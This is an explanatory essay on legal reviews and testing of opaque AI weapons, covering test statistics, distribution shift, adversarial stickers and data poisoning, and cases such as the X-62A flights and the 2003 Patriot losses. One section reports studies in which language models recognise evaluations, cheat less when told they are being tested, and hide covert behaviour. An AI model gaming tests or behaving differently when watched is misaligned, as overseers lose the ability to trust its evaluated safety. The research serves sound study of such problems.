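Engineers can compile a firing table because they know which conditions affect a rocket, such as range, wind and air temperature. They could make a similar table for the tank recogniser, but only someone who knew about the mud would think to include a column for the state of the ground.

### Can anyone foresee effects without knowing the mechanism?

The case against approving opaque systems runs roughly as follows:

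1. A reviewer must be able to foresee a weapon's effects.
2. Foreseeing them takes either tests that represent the conditions of use or knowledge of how the weapon works.
3. No set of tests can represent all of war.
4. So a reviewer who does not know how a weapon works cannot soundly approve it.

Reviewers almost certainly have to foresee a weapon's effects, because Article 36 concerns what would happen if forces used it. The disagreement is about how much foresight is enough. Goussac and Liivoja write that reviewers need "a full understanding" of a system and must be able to predict what it will do in normal use. If a full understanding included the reason for every output, no opaque system could pass review. The text of Article 36 does not require reviewers to know all those reasons.

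Foresight also cannot mean knowing each result in advance. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) takes an example from a UN research report, a drone that maps a network of tunnels on its own. The operators cannot know exactly what it will do because they do not know what is in the tunnels, and the same would be true if they sent a soldier. Wood argues that they need to know what the drone would do in a given situation, such as meeting a person in a narrow passage. This seems a reasonable standard for a reviewer too, and it is close to what a firing table provides.

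Tests and knowledge of the mechanism can be used together. Gunners, for example, use physics to decide which conditions to vary in their trials. A reviewer can also foresee some effects from limits outside the opaque part of the system. A drone with fuel for ten kilometres will not attack anything fifty kilometres away, whatever its network has learned. Engineers can also add a run-time monitor, a simpler component that stops the system when it leaves a permitted area. These limits restrict where mistakes can happen, but they do not make the system better at recognising an ambulance inside the area.

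No tests represent all of war, whether for rifles or for machine-designed weapons. The law requires reviewers to consider only a weapon's normal or expected use. William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, makes this point in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He writes that tests should reproduce the kind, source and quantity of data the system will receive and the tasks it will perform.

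Even within expected use, a learned system is harder to test than a shell. A shell fired in slightly colder air lands slightly short, so gunners can estimate where it will land at temperatures between those they have tested. Such estimates are less reliable for a network, because its output can change abruptly after a small change in the image. An enemy can also exploit this sensitivity. Buchan describes attackers altering the appearance of a school bus so that a system classifies it as a military transport. Deception is a normal part of war, and testers cannot test for methods that have not yet been invented.

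The argument therefore supports only a narrower conclusion. A reviewer who does not know how a learned system works has no sound basis for approving it for war in general, but might have one for approving it to shoot down missiles over the open sea, where tests can cover more of the likely conditions and there are usually few civilians. Explanation is one kind of evidence about effects. It is essential only where tests and outside limits leave too much unknown, which is most likely for a weapon that will operate among civilians.

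### Right answers for wrong reasons

Buchan warns that a good test record may be "more luck than judgement", but the luck need not be in the individual results. A recogniser that correctly classified 10,000 photographs of tanks on muddy ground would probably do just as well on the next 10,000 of the same kind. The luck was that tanks and mud appeared together, so the record is good evidence only about muddy fields.

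On Buchan's view, an unexplained system is suspect but not automatically unlawful. Buchan places the burden on technical experts because of the practical problems of reviewing AI, and does not cite a rule that specifically demands an explanation. If the experts cannot meet that burden, the reviewer may still approve the system under strict conditions, such as purely defensive use or constant human control. The reviewer might have to reject the system only if these conditions are impossible or inadequate.

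Goussac and Liivoja similarly value explanation for what it lets reviewers predict. They write that without one, assessing a system's reliability and foreseeing the consequences of its use can be "difficult (if not impossible)". It is easy to accept that these tasks can be difficult. They would be impossible for some systems and settings, but people predict the behaviour of many things they cannot explain.

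*Legal reviews of weapons, means and methods of warfare involving artificial intelligence*, a 2019 post on the ICRC's blog, includes explainability among sixteen elements that a state might consider. The post expressly takes no position on whether international law already requires a state to consider any of them, and the blog does not set ICRC policy.

The list also includes "reconstructability", meaning that people can piece together a system's inputs, functions and outputs well enough for a court to examine an attack. This is a reason to want information about a weapon even after it passes review. But reconstructing an attack may not require a full explanation of the weapon. If the tank recogniser hit a school bus, a stored image, the score and the version of the network would be enough to establish what went wrong, though not why the network made the mistake.

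Boothby wrote his piece after a US Cyber Command legal conference in April 2026 and organised it around ten questions. One is whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Another is whether good test results are enough when a system may reach "right answers for wrong reasons" and could later fail disastrously by applying the same logic. He also asks about AI systems that feed into one another, since the combination may be impossible to explain even if someone can explain each part.

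He does not directly answer the question about wrong reasons. He expects states to treat trust as a matter of degree and to set a threshold in national policy for each class of system, based on its function and the consequences of failure. Testers would then measure whether a particular system meets that threshold. On a scale from zero to ten, a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten, and most other uses of force a high or very high score.

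Graded thresholds fit the existing law fairly well, because nobody expects artillery to be perfectly accurate and the judges in Martić's case did not set a single limit. But trustworthiness is hard to measure. The tank recogniser, for example, would have scored highly in trials on muddy ground. Boothby wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that can make a system perform badly, including bias, hacking and deception by the AI itself. For an opaque system, such a list may be unobtainable, because testers cannot include a factor, such as mud, that they have never thought of.

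Boothby also considers what would happen if the law prohibited autonomous weapons whose AI nobody can explain. Some weapons can already search for, identify or decide to engage targets on their own, and he expects states fighting for survival to pursue any technology that promises a large advantage. This is a good reason to doubt that states would obey such a prohibition, but it does not show whether the law contains one.

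### The case that prediction is enough

Wood thinks explanation has little to do with using weapons lawfully. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. For example, anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, and close-in defence guns identify threats mainly by speed and heading. Soldiers who know when such a weapon works and when it fails can use it responsibly without being able to design or repair it. Wood sees no reason to demand more of them when the weapon contains a neural network, provided they can predict what it will do.

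Opacity may also do little harm where mistakes are unlikely. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by the US military research agency DARPA, AI pilots outperformed humans in several aspects of close air combat. Wood thinks these systems are almost certainly opaque, but that a fight between jets carries much less risk of hitting the wrong target.

Wood then asks who would use an explanation. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read one during the attack. An explanation written beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light the weapon might encounter, so any version short enough to use would be incomplete.

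A supervisor who can stop the weapon might benefit from an explanation, but may have only seconds to read it, and it might be wrong. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which software highlighted the parts of a dog's picture that an AI system had relied on. The highlighted areas looked almost the same whether the software was explaining why the picture might show a Siberian husky or why it might show a flute. A supervisor who saw only the husky explanation would feel reassured without good reason.

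Good explanations could also lead commanders to assume that anyone can operate a system, and to give it to people who have barely trained with it. Wood fears that explainability could become a "check box" that makes a weapon look acceptable, and would rather pair each system with a handler who has worked with it long enough to know how it behaves.

In the most serious example, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Wood attributes the disaster to failures in how the crew worked with the ship's Aegis combat system and with other units, not to uncertainty about how Aegis worked. The case is strong evidence that understanding a machine does not make its use safe, but it does not show that an opaque machine would have been safer. It also suggests that identifying aircraft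 is harder than the dogfighting example implies.

Most of Wood's objections concern people who use weapons in combat. A reviewer works before the weapon is fielded, has more time and can consult engineers. Wood agrees that explanations help engineers design systems and fix faults. The reviewer also does not need an explanation for every possible attack. Learning that the tank recogniser responds to the ground around a vehicle would be enough reason to order a trial on paved roads. That explanation would be short and usable, and more useful to the reviewer than another thousand photographs of muddy fields.

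Wood has since taken a more cautious position. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that, other things being equal, people should not deploy an opaque system unless it clearly improves the outcome. One of their reasons is that users may be unable to set suitable limits on a system if they do not know which mistakes it could make, or why.

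Wood and Rebera would rely on experienced commanders' judgement to manage the remaining risk. In their example, a commander about to face more threats than she can handle might let an opaque system deal only with incoming missiles and drones, so that she can think about everything else. This is sensible advice about when to use a system, but she cannot know from experience of war what a network has learned. They accept that nobody should deploy a system without a minimal understanding of it. Their position is fairly close to Buchan's, since both would allow some opaque systems within limits and require somebody who knows enough to choose those limits.

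### Medicines, dogs and soldiers

Defenders of opaque weapons can point out that people already rely on many things they cannot explain. Medicines are perhaps the most encouraging example, since regulators can approve a drug without knowing how it works if it does well in controlled trials. Those trials are informative because the patients resemble the people who will later take the drug, and because human bodies do not adapt to defeat a painkiller the way an enemy may adapt to defeat a weapon. Antibiotics are a closer parallel to weapons because bacteria evolve resistance, so doctors have to keep checking whether a drug that passed its trials still works. Patients can also usually refuse a treatment, a choice that civilians near a weapon do not have.

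Wood prefers to compare opaque systems with dogs that armies train for combat. Nobody can read a dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with it for years can usually predict what it will do and recognise when it is about to misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his dog, Buddy, including sniffing for food Buddy knows is there and sniffing for something to roll in. An animal psychologist might be better at explaining why dogs sniff but worse at predicting what Buddy will do.

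The comparison with dogs works best for a system that stays with one unit for years. It is less helpful for a single-use munition, because its operator has no chance to get to know it. Practice with identical copies would help, but only for use in similar conditions. A reviewer also has to decide before most of this experience exists. And unlike dogs, a thousand munitions with identical software could all share a blind spot and make the same mistake at once.

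Soldiers are opaque too. Reviewers don't examine how a recruit's brain makes decisions, and tired or frightened soldiers sometimes shoot the wrong people. If a learned system makes fewer such mistakes than soldiers do in the same conditions, rejecting it because nobody can explain it could lead to more civilian deaths. This is probably the best argument for approving an opaque weapon, but it depends on a fair comparison. Results on clear photographs, for example, are little help in judging whether a recogniser would do better than a soldier in smoke.

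Boothby agrees that human fallibility matters and expects people to make more errors as warfare speeds up. In his view, human errors differ from AI errors mainly in that other people can identify, understand, learn from and even forgive them. With AI, it may be impossible to find out in time, or at all, what went wrong, which makes it harder to learn from the error and to decide who was responsible.

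He may overestimate how well people can explain their actions. Wood points out that humans are opaque even to themselves, and a soldier's account of a split-second decision may be sincere but wrong. Engineers also have some advantages over an officer investigating a shooting. They can feed the same image to the same network, change one detail at a time and see which changes alter the answer. They can then install a correction in every copy of the network.

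Still, soldiers and investigators share much knowledge about the world, so if a soldier says that he mistook a camera for a rocket launcher, his commander has some idea of which other objects might cause the same mistake. Engineers who found that their weapon had attacked a school bus could retrain its recogniser on pictures of school buses. The weapon would probably stop attacking them, but unless the engineers discovered that the recogniser was responding to mud, it might attack the next muddy tractor.

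## How much can testing prove about an opaque system?

Engineers who retrain a recogniser after an error will want to test it again. If it makes no mistakes, the reviewer still has to decide how much that result proves. This can be calculated exactly with statistics, but only under assumptions that tend not to hold in war.

### What a clean run of trials shows

If the recogniser correctly classifies all 100 vehicles that testers show it, its true error rate may still be above zero. A recogniser that gets 1 vehicle in 100 wrong has a 0.99 chance of being right each time, so its chance of being right 100 times in a row is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The testers therefore can't rule out an error rate of 1 in 100. If it got 1 vehicle in 20 wrong, the chance would be only 0.6%, so they can be fairly sure that its error rate is lower than 1 in 20.

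Statisticians often draw the line at 5%. They look for the error rate *p* at which a clean run of *n* trials would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This value of *p* is the 95% upper bound on the error rate, and it is close to 3/*n*. For 100 clean trials, the formula gives 2.95% and 3/*n* gives 3%. It takes 2,995 clean trials to show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

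The 95% describes the test method, not the probability that this particular weapon is safe. If many recognisers with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 each went through 2,995 trials, about 5% of them would make no mistakes. Even a recogniser with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would make at least one mistake in that many trials about a quarter of the time.

One error in 2,995 trials raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000. Testers who want to allow for one error and still show a rate below 1 in 1,000 need 4,742 trials. They should choose that number before they start, because if they keep adding trials until the result looks good, they will pass bad systems more than 5% of the time. If the engineers retrain the network to remove the error, they have a new system, and strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

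Neither the formula nor the law sets an acceptable error rate. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) concludes that reviewers can only decide the acceptable rate case by case.

### Why war breaks the assumptions

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that testers judge each outcome correctly, and that they draw the test conditions from those of actual use.

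Two minutes of video of a tank, at 25 frames a second, contain 3,000 pictures, but they are closer to one trial than to 3,000, because a recogniser that classifies the first picture correctly will probably classify the rest correctly too. Correct results on all of them therefore do not show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, as correct results on 3,000 independent pictures could.

Testers can check a system that recognizes tanks against vehicles they parked themselves, because they know which ones are tanks. A system like Lavender, which marks people as suspected fighters, is much harder to check because nobody may ever find out whether some of those people were fighters. If the testers' own labels are wrong in 1 of every 200 cases, they cannot reliably measure an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

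The assumption about test conditions causes the most trouble. Testers cannot draw a random sample of future battles, because armed forces do not know where they will fight, in which season or against whom. Fighting also changes the scene, adding smoke, rubble, burnt-out cars and families fleeing in trucks. The enemy reacts too, so a condition that made up 1% of the trials, such as tanks under a certain kind of netting, could occur in most of the fighting.

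### A campaign with more towns

Test results can mislead even if the enemy does not adapt. Suppose a recogniser misclassifies 0.1% of vehicles in open country and 5% in towns. If 10% of the test cases come from towns, the overall error rate is:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

The army then fights a campaign in which 80% of the vehicles are in towns:

0.2 × 0.1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.02%

The error rate is almost seven times as high, although the recogniser has not changed. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it meets in use. More trials with the original mix would only have made the 0.59% estimate more precise.

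Testers could have predicted the 4% if they had known to keep separate figures for towns and open country. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious case. Engineers train a weapon on many kinds of landscape but validate it only in temperate parts of Europe. As they keep adjusting it to do well there, it may get worse in tropical settings, even though its training data included them.

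Estimating a separate error rate for each set of conditions also requires many more trials. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three levels of light make 60 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 in each would take 179,700 trials in total, all without an error.

### Why ordinary weapons need fewer trials

Engineers know how an ordinary weapon works, so they rarely test it in every combination of conditions. They know, for example, that cold thickens a mechanical fuze's lubricant and damp corrodes its spring, so they can concentrate on the coldest and dampest conditions and expect the fuze to do better in milder ones. They also know that the fuze works the same way over a town as over a farm, so they can leave that difference out of the trials. If they have good reason to think two conditions affect the weapon separately, they can test them one at a time.

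A learned system is much harder to test with only a few trials, because its engineers have no theory for identifying the worst case or deciding which conditions they can ignore. A recogniser might do well in rain and at dusk, for example, but fail on a rainy evening when headlights reflect off the road.

A computer can run a recogniser on 30,000 stored pictures in minutes, while firing 30,000 shells would be very expensive. Most of the expense of testing a recogniser is in collecting pictures that are independent, correctly labelled and typical of the places where the army will fight. Engineers can generate artificial scenes more cheaply, but they may leave out the same things they forgot in the trials. Cummings (2026) argues in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, from experience with self-driving cars, that real-world testing is essential for finding hidden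 faults and that relying on simulation alone could be catastrophic for weapons.

### Failures too rare to test for

Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 can make a mistake likely when a munition searches for its own targets, because it examines many objects. If it examines one object a second for half an hour, and none of them is a tank, it has to be right 1,800 times. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999^1,800, or about 83%. To keep that chance below 1%, the error rate per object would have to be below about 1 in 179,000. Showing this would take more than half a million trials without an error.

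In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked through the same problem at a more extreme scale. They were concerned with software for uses such as controlling aircraft and arming nuclear warheads. A typical requirement was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that reliable would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

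Extrapolating from the faults engineers have already fixed does not make the requirement practical to meet. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli used, a program failed on 98% of inputs with one fault removed, but on only 0.08% with six removed. If this trend continued, engineers would need to remove 23 faults to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

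Another approach is to have three teams write separate versions of a program and use the output most versions agree on. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption of independence by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent failures would have, probably because some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle correctly. Three neural networks that vote on a target could make the same mistakes if engineers trained them all on tanks in muddy fields.

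Later work has not removed the limit. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that scientific grounds support only relatively modest claims of reliability. The safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

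Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, propose making critical systems simple enough for engineers to analyse mathematically. Nobody can analyse a large neural network this way as it stands, but engineers could analyse a run-time monitor that keeps the weapon inside a permitted area. They would then use trials to estimate how often the target recogniser makes mistakes within that area.

Few battlefield weapons need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, since soldiers make mistakes and artillery misses far more often than that. These calculations matter most where one failure could kill thousands of people, as with nuclear weapons, or where thousands of copies share the same fault.

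### Accidental cues

The recogniser that detects mud is an invented example, but researchers have documented similar failures. In 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. Their 20 training photographs had snow behind every wolf and none of the huskies, and the classifier learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its results to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The classifier had got eight right, and its two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without any. Ten of the students trusted it, and only 12 suggested it might be using snow.

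A similar problem arose by accident in a medical study. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues reported training a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. The network gave a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it 93% of the time on new X-rays from those two systems, but about 82% of the time on X-rays from a third. Pneumonia was far more common in the X-rays from one of the two original systems, and networks could identify almost perfectly where an X-ray came from. The network could therefore have improved its results by identifying the hospital instead of the disease.

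Testing on X-rays held out from the original set could not reveal the problem, because they contained the same cue. The finding is relevant to any weapon software that learns to classify sensor data, including images, radar, sonar and intercepted signals. A firing range can also create its own cue. If all the tanks on it are rusty hulks and all the civilian vans are new, a network trained there may learn to detect rust rather than tanks.

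### Deliberate deception

An enemy can also create misleading cues on purpose. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues designed black and white stickers to make a network misread a stop sign. The network had classified 91% of its ordinary test pictures correctly. With the stickers on, it mistook the sign for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit in 85% of video frames filmed from a moving car. In the same year, Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle with a pattern calculated to mislead a standard image classifier, which labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

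Both teams had full access to the network they attacked, which an enemy would usually lack. But an enemy could capture a munition and copy its software, or practise on a similar network, because a pattern designed to fool one network often fools others.

Random trials reveal very little about whether an enemy could deceive a recogniser with a deliberately chosen pattern. A pattern that would not turn up by chance in a million photographs could be on every enemy vehicle within weeks of its discovery, so a low 3/*n* bound on the failure rate does not rule out frequent failures in combat. Testers have to search for such patterns themselves, and if they find none, a more skilful enemy still might. The danger applies mainly to recognisers that sense things an enemy can alter or imitate, and not to an AI-designed warhead with no computer, which has no classifier to deceive.

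### Language models that recognise tests

Language models can help to plan missions, summarise intelligence about targets or attack computer networks. Testing them is harder still, because they can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 76% and 89% on the same kind of measure as in the pneumonia study, where guessing would score 50%. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. A 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 95% on records of models using software tools to carry out tasks.

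These results show what models can recognise when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted. Reading a model's answers is not a reliable way to find out. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with public weights. For all six, the researchers could distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations, with some errors, by measuring activity inside the network. Yet when they gave the models questions from a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test.

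A model's ability to recognise a test matters to a reviewer only if it changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

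In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports that a model's covert behaviour increased when researchers removed its reasoning about being tested. This suggests that a model can look safer in a test than it would be in use.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially. A false description of the purpose had the opposite effect to a true one. A reviewer therefore cannot simply add a safety margin on the assumption that a model will behave somewhat worse in the field.

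Developers disagree more about how much it matters that models recognise tests than about whether they do. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. The company had earlier withheld the full results of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the chance to commit blackmail and attempt murder (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often recognised the tests, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations.

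All these experiments used general-purpose language models, not weapons. They probably have little bearing on a small recogniser that can only output "tank" or "bus", although it could still pick up an accidental cue from a test range. They are more relevant to a model that plans attacks or operates a cyber weapon. Military exercises often feature invented countries, which might be enough for such a model to detect that it is being tested. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a Chinese model, flagged the scenario as probably fictional during one test.

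Building tests from real use can make them harder for a model to detect. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes replaying real conversations from a recent model, with the names removed, to see how a new model handles them. Armed forces could do something similar with records of past operations. The model might then be unable to distinguish the test from real use, but a future enemy may fight differently from those in the records.

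## How do armed forces test learned systems, and whose data do they use?

Armed forces test a weapon in stages. The maker's engineers start years before a reviewer has to decide anything, and military testers take over as the weapon gets closer to service. Testing a learned system also takes data, such as thousands of labelled pictures, and the maker often holds most of it.

### The stages of testing

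In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that the Air Force had no settled way of testing AI. It recommended that the Air Force choose a senior officer or official to lead the work, and wanted testing to continue once a system was in use. The Pentagon has since published testing instructions for all the armed services. These are probably among the most detailed that any government has made public.

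The instructions keep an old division of labour, described in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Contractors and government testers do developmental testing to find design faults before production. Government testers then do operational testing to see whether the weapon works in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing to see how well it destroys targets and withstands attack.

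The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives non-binding advice on developmental testing. It warns that requirements are often too broad, inconsistent or impossible to test. "Recognise enemy tanks", for example, does not specify whether a burnt-out tank counts. It also warns that black-box components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

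One recommended method uses a computer to search for the conditions in which a system starts to fail. For the tank recogniser, a program could gradually dim the light, turn the vehicle and add fog until the answer changed. It would vary only the features that the engineers had specified. Another method, cognitive instrumentation, records what the software perceives and decides during a test. If a drone flies past a tank, the record might show whether it failed to recognise the tank or recognised it and chose another target.

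Operational testing has binding rules, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). In July 2026 the manual was still on the department's official list, *DoW Issuances*, with no recorded changes. It divides the data for a learned system into four sets:

| Data | Purpose | Do the developers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Setting the network's weights | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how well it learns and adjusting the training | Yes |
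| Test | Measuring the finished network | Yes, and the testers have it too |
| Independent test | Judging how the network would perform in operations | No |

Testers withhold the independent set because developers can tune a system to a test they have seen, even without meaning to. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a recogniser, each of which gets 5% of vehicles wrong, and tries them all on the same 400 pictures. Each version will make 20 mistakes on average, but if their mistakes are independent, the luckiest will make only about 12. The company could then submit that version with an apparent error rate of 3%, although its error rate on new pictures would still be 5%.

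The independent set must not share any items with the other three. It has to represent expected operations, and it should include faulty inputs and kinds of examples the developers did not train on. Secrecy alone is not enough, because testers who took their pictures at the same muddy training ground as the company would still miss the tank recogniser's fault.

The testers then examine the network as part of the whole weapon, where it may behave differently. For example, engineers sometimes have to compress a network to fit a munition's small onboard computer, and the Department of Defense wants testers to consider how this affects the network's performance. Testers also have to allow for chance in training, since the same data can produce a different network each time.

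Much of this testing combines real trials with simulation. A real drone might fly over an empty range while a computer feeds it pictures of a crowded market. The testers can see how it fails without endangering anyone, but they first have to check that the simulation resembles the real weapon and its surroundings closely enough.

When soldiers use the system in trials, testers assess both how accurate it is and how well the soldiers understand it. They check whether the soldiers can predict what it will do and notice when it leaves the conditions it can handle. The manual also lists interpretability, meaning how far people can interpret the model's decisions, as something to evaluate, but sets no minimum for it, so a poor result would not automatically stop a weapon.

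Testers also attack the system as an enemy would. Live-fire testing of AI has to include corrupting the data a system learns from (data poisoning) and deceiving the system in use (evasion), as the stickers on the stop sign did. Testers also question the system and try to extract information from it.

Testing continues once the weapon is in service. The Department of Defense requires a plan for monitoring changes in the weapon's design or surroundings, with criteria for when to test again. Testers must also support safeguards such as automatic alerts and a way to restore an earlier version of the software. Restoring the earlier version would not correct past mistakes, and someone would still have to find out which targets the newer version had misclassified.

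These rules leave out some of the most advanced systems. They focus on networks that learn from labelled examples. They do not apply to generative AI, such as language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, guided by a score. The department promised to extend the manual when test procedures for these systems mature.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

Reinforcement learning produced some of the AI pilots that have flown a real fighter. DARPA began flying learned pilots on the X-62A in December 2022, having earlier run the AlphaDogfight Trials in simulation. The X-62A is an F-16 with extra computers that let it imitate other aircraft, and the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies it from Edwards Air Force Base in California.

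The first flights used simulated opponents and weapons, with various starting positions. DARPA reported no major problems, but the results differed somewhat from those in the ground simulators. By September 2023 the teams had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

That month the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with head-on encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA did not announce who won.

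The teams used safeguards that did not depend on the learned pilots. Human pilots sat in the cockpit and could switch the AI off, and the aircraft would automatically return to its ordinary flight controls if it exceeded set limits. The AI also had to follow the rules that human pilots observe in training, such as keeping a minimum distance from the other aircraft. According to DARPA, the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

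The flights are good evidence that engineers can put an opaque system inside limits they understand and test it there without losing an aircraft. They are weaker evidence about any one learned pilot, because the teams kept changing the software and, strictly speaking, each change restarts the count of successful trials. They also provide little evidence about lawful targeting, because the AI faced one known opponent and did not have to distinguish a fighter from an airliner.

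### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot, an American air-defence system, failed at that kind of task during the invasion of Iraq. It classified objects on its radar using rules that engineers had written and could read, rather than learned rules.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. British investigators found that its criteria for identifying these missiles covered types used worldwide, when they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

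On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. The system was largely automatic and its crews had learned to trust it, which made sense if they expected heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. The coalition had about 60 Patriot units and flew some 41,000 sorties. If every unit had observed every sortie, there would have been almost 2.5 million chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even a very low error rate could therefore kill someone, and ordinary test programmes don't reproduce such crowded skies.

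But the board noted that Patriot's system for identifying friendly aircraft had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the losses, wrote that earlier operational tests had also revealed classification mistakes. The Army did not correct them or prepare its crews for them. More realistic tests might have revealed more faults, but they would not have helped if the Army had not acted on those results either.

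### What reaches the reviewer

A reviewer usually sees test results only after others have selected and summarised them. A trial produces raw data such as video, sensor logs and the score for each object, which evaluators turn into tables and then into a report. Under *DoD Manual 5000.101*, the services' test organisations write that report, and the Department of Defense requires them to record unexpected behaviour.

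The official who manages a weapon programme must also give the test organisations the training data and the model's technical specifications. The manual contains no similar right for the lawyers who carry out the legal review. They may be able to ask for the data, but they would need to know what to ask for.

Testers and developers also prepare "model cards", short documents describing a network's purpose, performance and limits. A card for the tank recogniser might correctly list its accuracy as 99% but leave out the mud. A lawyer would learn more from seeing the pictures the recogniser got wrong and knowing who chose the test data.

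British lawyers ask for test results early, but the people who run the tests may not have collected what the lawyers need. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (2026), Sari and Evans found that JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's AI policy, has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on legal matters, and that its passages on assurance do not mention the law. A handbook that accompanies the policy gives extensive guidance on ethical assurance, but its section on legal governance was still unpublished when they wrote.

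A team could therefore follow the British guidance carefully and measure a recogniser's overall accuracy and bias, but never measure how often it mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier in rain. The lawyer might not learn of the gap until the finished equipment was about to enter service.

### Data that belongs to the maker

The company that built a learned system often has the fullest evidence about it, including the training data, the versions that failed and the results of every internal test. In their article for the Lieber Institute, Goussac and Liivoja point out that a legal review could use this material, but that contracts and companies' proprietary interests can restrict access to it. A company may fear that its data will reach a competitor, or it may have licensed the data under terms that forbid sharing.

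The Department of Defense tries to deal with this before it signs a contract. Its test organisations work with the programme manager to get access to the training and validation data, the network's design and weights, and the training settings. They need enough detail to check the company's own results. With this access, a tester could spot the mud in the tank recogniser's training pictures within an afternoon.

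A government has less influence over a product that already exists. Sari and Evans describe two ways Britain acquires military AI. Traditionally, the ministry identifies a need and pays companies to meet it, with a legal review when it first commits money. Increasingly, companies develop products with private investment and then offer them to the armed forces. Anduril, an American arms company, advertises that it doesn't wait for customers to tell it what they need.

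If the British defence ministry decides to buy a privately developed attack drone, the drone has to pass a legal review. By then its maker has chosen the data and finished most of the design. Article 36 does not apply to companies, and most small ones have no lawyer who knows the law of war. JSP 936 tells companies to obtain their own legal advice, but Sari and Evans argue that only the government can decide what its legal obligations require.

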